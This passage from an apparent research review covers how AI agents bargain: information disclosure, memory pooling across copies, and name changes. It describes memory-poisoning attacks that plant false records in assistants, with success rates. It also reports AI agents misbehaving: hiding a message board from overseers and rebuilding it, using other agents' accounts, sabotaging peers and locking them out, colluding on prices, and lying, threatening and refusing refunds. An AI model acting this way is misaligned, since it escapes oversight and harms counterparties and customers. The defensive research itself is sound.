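| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

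In trade, the two models that had struggled with coarse information did better with exact values, while the two already near the maximum did worse. With only two kinds of goods, a ranking was often enough to find a good swap, and exact values then mainly helped an agent claim more of the gain.

This can reduce the total gain. Suppose A has two units of X and B has two units of Y. A values each X at 1 and each Y at 3, while B values each X at 3 and each Y at 1. If they swap everything, each gains 4. If A instead demands two Y for one X, A gains 5 and B gains 1, so the total falls from 8 to 6. B may still accept, because a gain of 1 is better than nothing.

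The demand would be riskier if A knew only that B preferred X, because B would refuse it if B valued X at 1.5 and Y at 1. Erdogan and colleagues show a negotiation between two Claude Sonnet 5 agents that followed the same pattern, although exact values helped that model on average. With coarse information, the agents swapped two X for two Y. With full information, A got two Y for one X, which reduced the total gain by a quarter.

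Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers both the other side's gain and the total. In markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to make such counteroffers, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total gain, and the first agent's fell by 22.5.

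The auction losses have a different cause. The agents' prices still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. If all the profitable pairs had traded, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 would have achieved more than 99% of the possible gain. But full information led sellers to ask for more with every model, and buyers to offer less with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. For example, a seller with a cost of $60 might ask for $90 because it knows the buyer would pay $100, while the buyer, who knows the seller's cost, offers $70. Neither can revise its price, so they don't trade and lose a gain of $40.

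Full information is more useful when good trades are hard to find. When there were ten kinds of goods instead of two, full information raised the total gain for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged. GPT-5.1's total gain rose from 63.8% of the maximum to 80.4%. Agents can also get some of this information by talking. When Erdogan and colleagues extended conversations from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1 gained 30.6 percentage points if the agents began knowing only their own values, but 2.8 if they began with full information.

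The same pattern appeared when different models were paired. Full disclosure lowered results in auctions for all six pairings of four models, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points, while its effect in trade depended on the pair.

### Who makes the last offer

In single-good bargaining, the price does not change the total gain, so Erdogan and colleagues scored how evenly the agents divided it. If one side gets a share s, the score is 4s(1 − s), which is 1 for an equal split and 0 if one side takes everything. Failing to agree also scores 0. Agents given coarse information knew whether a deal could benefit both sides, and those given full information knew both reserve prices.

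Full information often made agreements more likely but less equal. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70% to 93.3%, but the average score of its agreements fell from 0.84 (the score for a 70–30 split) to 0.24 (the score for a split of about 94–6).

The agent that moved first got most of the gain. With two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer got 68.8% of the gain with coarse information and 97.3% with full information, while sellers who could only respond got 27.4% and 0.4%. An agent with full information knows the least the other side will accept, so it has little reason to offer more.

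This advantage, which Erdogan and colleagues describe as one of starting, may come from making the last offer. Negotiations had two, four or six messages, and the final message could only accept or refuse, so the agent that started also made the last offer. In theory, if there is no penalty for delay, that agent can wait and then demand nearly everything. GPT-5.1 behaved somewhat like this in the six-message games. With full information, 56.7% of its negotiations reached the fifth message, the last that could contain an offer, compared with 16.7% with coarse information. In about three-quarters of those last offers, it demanded a larger share than in its previous offer.

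Other models used longer conversations to reach a compromise. Claude Opus 5.5's average score with full information rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. Grok 4.7 stayed close to the theory even with six messages. Its sellers got 98.7% of the gain when they started and 17.4% when they responded.

### When only one side knows

When both sides learn everything, neither has an informational advantage, so tests in which only one side is informed show more clearly whether information gives an agent leverage. Erdogan and colleagues ran such a test in single-good bargaining and found that an informed agent that moved second could still get less than its uninformed opponent. This is unsurprising in the shortest games, where an agent that can only accept or refuse has little use for the other side's reserve price.

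*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested one-sided information in a setting where it could matter more. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date and warranty. The weight each side put on each term was private and varied at random. The buyer, the seller, both or neither got a list showing which terms were critical, important or flexible for the other side. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

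When only the seller had the list, the seller did worse than when neither side had one, and the buyer did better. This is surprising because an informed agent should be able to concede terms that matter little to it and ask for something valuable in return. The buyer did gain when only it had the list. When both sides had lists, the sum of their scores rose slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148, but the seller still scored lower than when neither had one.

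The agents had understood the list, since they identified the other side's priorities early and accurately in their written reasoning. To find out what went wrong, Cosentino and colleagues scored each new offer on how far it moved towards what the agent believed the other side wanted, and separately on how far it moved towards the agent's own top priorities. A good bargainer would do both at once. The agents often conceded what they thought the other side wanted without gaining on their own priorities, and the informed side often got less in return for its concessions than the uninformed side did.

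Final agreements depended much more on the first price proposed than on the two sides' valuations. When agents had to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return, individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

This seems to conflict with the sharp demands that Erdogan and colleagues observed, but the agents had different kinds of information. An agent with a list of the other side's priorities can tell how to please it, while an agent with exact values can also tell how little the other side would accept. Erdogan and colleagues also tested mostly newer models. Giving GPT-6 Sol or Grok 4.7 a list of the other side's priorities, without giving the other side one, would help show which difference matters more.

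### Bargaining with a record

Few experiments have agents bargain repeatedly with the same counterpart while keeping a record of earlier deals. Those described so far in this section either consist of single encounters or don't vary what the agents remember. To measure the value of memory in bargaining, an experiment would have to give one of two AI agents a longer record of their past deals than the other, and none of these does.

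*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba, is the closest study. In it, 18 models ran online stores for a simulated year, starting with 100,000 yuan and buying stock from a pool of 576 suppliers. Each model completed five of these simulated years. When an agent's context reached 120,000 tokens, the software deleted the oldest exchanges until it had freed about 60,000 tokens. Agents could keep up to 20 notes that survived these deletions, so they could record what a supplier had charged last time.

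Few of the models seem to have used such knowledge to get better prices. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, and 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of pushing the price down as the year went on. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, made by the same team as the benchmark, improved most, bargaining prices down over repeated orders.

Fixed rules set the suppliers' every price and concession, and a language model only put them into words, so the suppliers were not AI agents in the usual sense. A longer memory should help a buyer against a supplier whose fixed rules it doesn't know, so the lack of improvement is striking. But the buyers may still have used their records, since one that got close to a supplier's lowest price on the first order would have had little left to gain.

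The benchmark also doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of capability. Every model had the same notes and context limit, but how much history it lost depended on how it worked. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the year in 432 turns and lost about four context windows' worth of text, while GPT-5.5 lost 28. Running each model with and without its notes would show how much the notes helped.

No model did best at everything. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money, ending the year with about 1.43 million yuan, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but ranked in the middle on profit.

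## Persistent and pooled memory in systems of many agents

Most of the agents described so far learned only from their own encounters. Deployed agents can also learn from each other's encounters, because thousands of copies of one agent can share the same records. The agents they deal with may treat each copy as one they have never met. Two-player theory doesn't account for this shared memory. It also assumes that a player's memory is accurate, which may be false if other people can write to it.

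### What a pool of copies can learn

In the earlier example, the supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $20 to $100, and each buyer would pay up to $100. A buyer with one offer and no other information should offer $60, which earns $20 on average. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a buyer's agent approach the supplier one after another and share what they learn. The first offers $60. If the supplier accepts, the second offers $40, and if not, the second offers $80. Each offer halves the range of possible costs, so after seven offers the copies know the cost to within 63 cents. The other 993 can offer the top of that range and earn almost $40 each on average. The copies earn more than $39,000 in total, compared with $20,000 if each had acted alone. A single buyer who made one offer a month would need seven months to learn as much.

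This works only if the supplier's cost stays the same and its agent accepts any price above cost, as it should with a customer it will never meet again. Suppose the cost is $30 and the supplier's agent knows that all the offers come from one buyer. It can then act as if its cost were $80, which means refusing six of the first seven offers and giving up about $260 in profit. But if the copies take the refusals as evidence of its real cost, the other 993 each pay $80, which is $50 above cost. The pool therefore has leverage only as long as the supplier doesn't know the offers come from one buyer.

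Pooling memory also makes it easier to justify testing whether an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates unconditionally or plays grim. For a lone player, the test is worthwhile only if unconditional cooperation is more likely than grim. But suppose 1,000 copies of an agent are each playing a long game against a different copy of the same opponent, and one of them defects as a test. If the opponent plays grim, that copy loses 2 points a round. If the opponent cooperates unconditionally, all 1,000 copies can defect and gain 2 points a round each. The test is then worthwhile if the chance of an unconditional cooperator is above 1 in 1,001.

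If the opponent's copies also share records and retaliate together, the test puts all 1,000 games at risk and the threshold returns to one-half. The advantage comes from only one side pooling its records.

Agents that pool their memory can also learn an opponent's complicated habits. A single agent might need 100,000 rounds to learn a weak habit that depends on the last five outcomes, but 1,000 copies can collect that many by playing 100 each. An opponent that randomises well has no habit to learn, so adding copies doesn't help.

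These examples assume that copies of the same opponent behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers some evidence for this. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents running the same model gave a branch of their software project the same name. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, because agents there will have different backgrounds and contexts.

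Agents that have to ask each other for information may do much worse than agents that read the same file. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. Each agent had only some of the relevant facts, and the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong choice. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

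Agents can also create a shared record that nobody intended them to have. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 set up a hidden message board and used techniques that other agents had posted there. OpenAI cleared the board without realizing what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it.

### Changing names to escape a record

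A record of past behaviour offers no protection against an agent that can return under a new name. If everyone else in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates with strangers, an agent that defects and then changes its name earns 5 points every round, while one that keeps its name and cooperates earns 3. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that others may have little reason to trust AI agents, because their owners can easily create and destroy them.

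One response is to make newcomers earn trust. Established players can defect against every newcomer in its first round, and cooperate afterwards only if the newcomer cooperated. An agent that keeps changing its name then earns 0 and 5 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5, which is less than it would earn by keeping its name.

Honest newcomers bear this loss as well. If an owner starts a new copy for every ten-round job, the copies average 2.7 a round instead of 3. In 2001, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick proved that some loss of this kind is hard to avoid. In a large population whose members can change names and sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium can sustain much more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept worse treatment at first.

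An account name may belong to more than one agent. Anderson reports that copies of Mythos 5 used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

### When others can write to an agent's memory

A counterpart with no memory can have lasting influence over an agent if it can plant something in that agent's records. For instance, the agents that Liu and colleagues tested cooperated more once their records contained invented rounds of cooperation.

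Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different attempts by 31 companies to make AI assistants remember them as trusted sources or recommend them in future. All 31 were real businesses rather than criminals. Microsoft doesn't report how often the attempts worked, but notes that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. A supplier that succeeded would have an advantage over its competitors before the buyer's agent asked for a price.

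*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested in the laboratory whether assistants would store false memories about their users and act on them in later conversations. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 in a set of 200 tests. When an assistant retrieved a false memory during a task that involved taking actions, it did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Some defences reduced the number of false memories stored, but they didn't work reliably across models or against attackers who adapted.

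In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested individual agents on series of tasks after a single misleading text had entered their records. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the text affected at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used. After the researchers improved the text, the range was 30% to 71%. The agents sometimes copied the planted material into new records, so deleting the original would not always have removed it. The researchers did not test shared memory, but if copies of an agent shared one memory, a text that one copy accepted could presumably affect them all.

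The evidence is mixed on whether an agent with a longer memory is easier to steer. Yang and colleagues also tested agents whose memories already held about 50 harmless conversations. The planted text then influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks, because there were many other records the agent could retrieve instead. With one memory system, Letta, the share fell from about 15% to zero.

However, a large honest record can help protect an agent only if the agent retrieves it. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), planted records were a small minority of an agent's memory but made up 23 of the 48 records it retrieved. An agent is also more exposed if it consults many records for each decision. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a Llama model stored about 99% of planted records but almost never acted on them when it consulted three records at a time. Attacks succeeded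 more often when it consulted ten.

Deleting true records has had less effect than adding false ones. When Monoli and colleagues removed the defections of an opponent that always defected from the agents' record late in the game, cooperation fell by 5.1 percentage points, about as much as it did among agents with an unaltered record. Deletion might have a larger effect if the opponent were willing to cooperate. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that presenting the same history in a different format could also change behaviour in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, though less than changing how the instructions described the game.

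### Exploitation and collusion in groups

Hammond and colleagues warn that people could gain a great deal by deploying agents that learn others' weaknesses through repeated interaction. They also describe a risk of "agentic inequality", in which people with stronger agents, or more of them, out-negotiate or exploit everyone else. Better performance increasingly depends on how much computing an agent uses for each task, so wealthier users may be able to buy an advantage in each negotiation. Hammond and colleagues are arguing about what could happen, and they don't measure how much an agent would gain.

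Anthropic's experiments provide some evidence on unequal capability. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Because the reports overlapped, the agent could in principle identify the liar from contradictions. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. All the models had the same kind of evidence, but the weaker ones made less use of it and so were easier to mislead.

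The evidence on collusion is stronger, and some of it comes from real markets. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets overall. In an Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents with the same costs competed on price. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they could talk privately. Even with no communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

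The public list served as a shared memory, which may have been all the agents needed to keep prices up. But agents that think alike might also choose similar prices without responding to each other. Repeating the experiment with different models, and hiding the past prices in some markets, would help tell these explanations apart.

In another experiment, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others at first. They sabotaged each other's work, and in many runs one copy locked the others out of the system. 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

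Some of the truces still favoured one side. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the speed of their programs and let the winner take over. The agent using Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour it, and the others conceded when they lost. This agent gained by predicting what the others would accept, a small example of leverage from modelling depth. Locking the others out depended instead on having the necessary permissions.

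None of these experiments paired agents that had different amounts of memory, or let only some agents pool records. In the group decisions and the programming conflict, every agent in a group also ran the same model, so the results compare strong groups with weak ones and don't show what a strong agent can do to a weak one. Developers' safety reports contain little evidence on this. According to Anderson, their only tests with several agents are Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

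### Equal access to records

If one side pools its records, the obvious remedy is to give the other side access to the same record of their dealings. This protects a supplier that would otherwise treat every copy of a buyer's agent as a stranger. It also makes false entries easier to detect, because each side can compare the record with its own. The two sides should usually cooperate more, since each can now reward and punish what the other's copies do. But some language models cooperate less when they see long histories, so showing them the full record could have the opposite effect.

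Opening the records to the whole market would be riskier. Anthropic's price experiment suggests that sellers who can see each other's prices may be able to collude without communicating. Letting each pair see only the records of its own dealings avoids most of this problem.

Agents with equal records can also differ in how well they use them, as the experiment with the lying source showed. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could subsidise access to AI to reduce this kind of inequality.

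### Expiry of records

Deleting records after a fixed time protects anyone whose reserve price or habits are on file. Cooperation can survive this if the records last long enough to make cheating unprofitable. For example, suppose everyone defects against an agent for as long as its last defection stays on record. If records last one round, cheating earns 5 and then 1, the same total as cooperating twice at 3 a round. If they last two rounds, cheating earns 7 over three rounds, compared with 9 for cooperating. Two rounds are enough for a patient agent in this example, but real records would have to last longer if partners didn't always check them.

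Expiry offers less protection against planted records. In longer series of tasks, Yang and colleagues found that the planted text had the most influence in the first ten sessions with four of the five memory systems, and that its influence then declined. If records had expired after 30 sessions, most of the damage would already have been done. Clearing all records could make an agent more vulnerable to the next attack, because genuine records compete with planted ones. Microsoft advises users to delete suspicious entries, which avoids this problem if users can recognise them. It also recommends that people consider a full reset if they have clicked on questionable links.

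The other side also has to believe that the records are gone. Hammond and colleagues argue that AI systems could have an advantage over people here if they could credibly commit to erasing private information.

### Persistent identity

Hammond and colleagues propose giving each agent a unique identifier so that others can build up a record of its conduct. This protects anyone who deals with strangers. It should also support cooperation, since agents that change their names would no longer cause others to distrust honest newcomers. But the identifier must be traceable to the agent's owner. If it belonged only to one copy of the agent, the owner could delete that copy and start another with a clean record.

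An identifier that reveals the owner would also help a supplier that faces 1,000 copies of one buyer's agent, because the supplier would know it was in a long relationship and could bargain accordingly. But the supplier would also become easier to track, since every buyer could look up how it had behaved with all the others, and this would help a pool learn its habits. Monitoring agents closely enough to maintain their reputations also raises privacy concerns.

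A lasting reputation can support threats as well as trust. Hammond and colleagues think this may be a smaller danger, because to build such a reputation an agent has to carry out threats that also hurt itself, and then escape punishment for them.

### Rules for agents that represent clients

Human lawyers and brokers work under rules about how they treat the other side. Before sending its own agents to bargain for people, Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the opposing party, according to Loupia (2026) in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*. Similar rules for AI agents would mainly protect people with weaker agents, who may not be able to protect themselves, since participants in Project Deal didn't seem to notice when a weaker model had represented them.

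A rule that agents must never harm the other side would weaken cooperation, because they couldn't retaliate against defection and anyone who knew this could exploit them. Rules would have to allow a proportionate response, such as refusing to deal until the other side kept its word. They would also have to distinguish between counterparts and competitors, because sellers' agents that hold back from competing with each other harm their customers.

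Developers could instead train agents to resist exploitation, but this can lead them to exploit others. Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8, but because they were left out together, it isn't clear how much each contributed.
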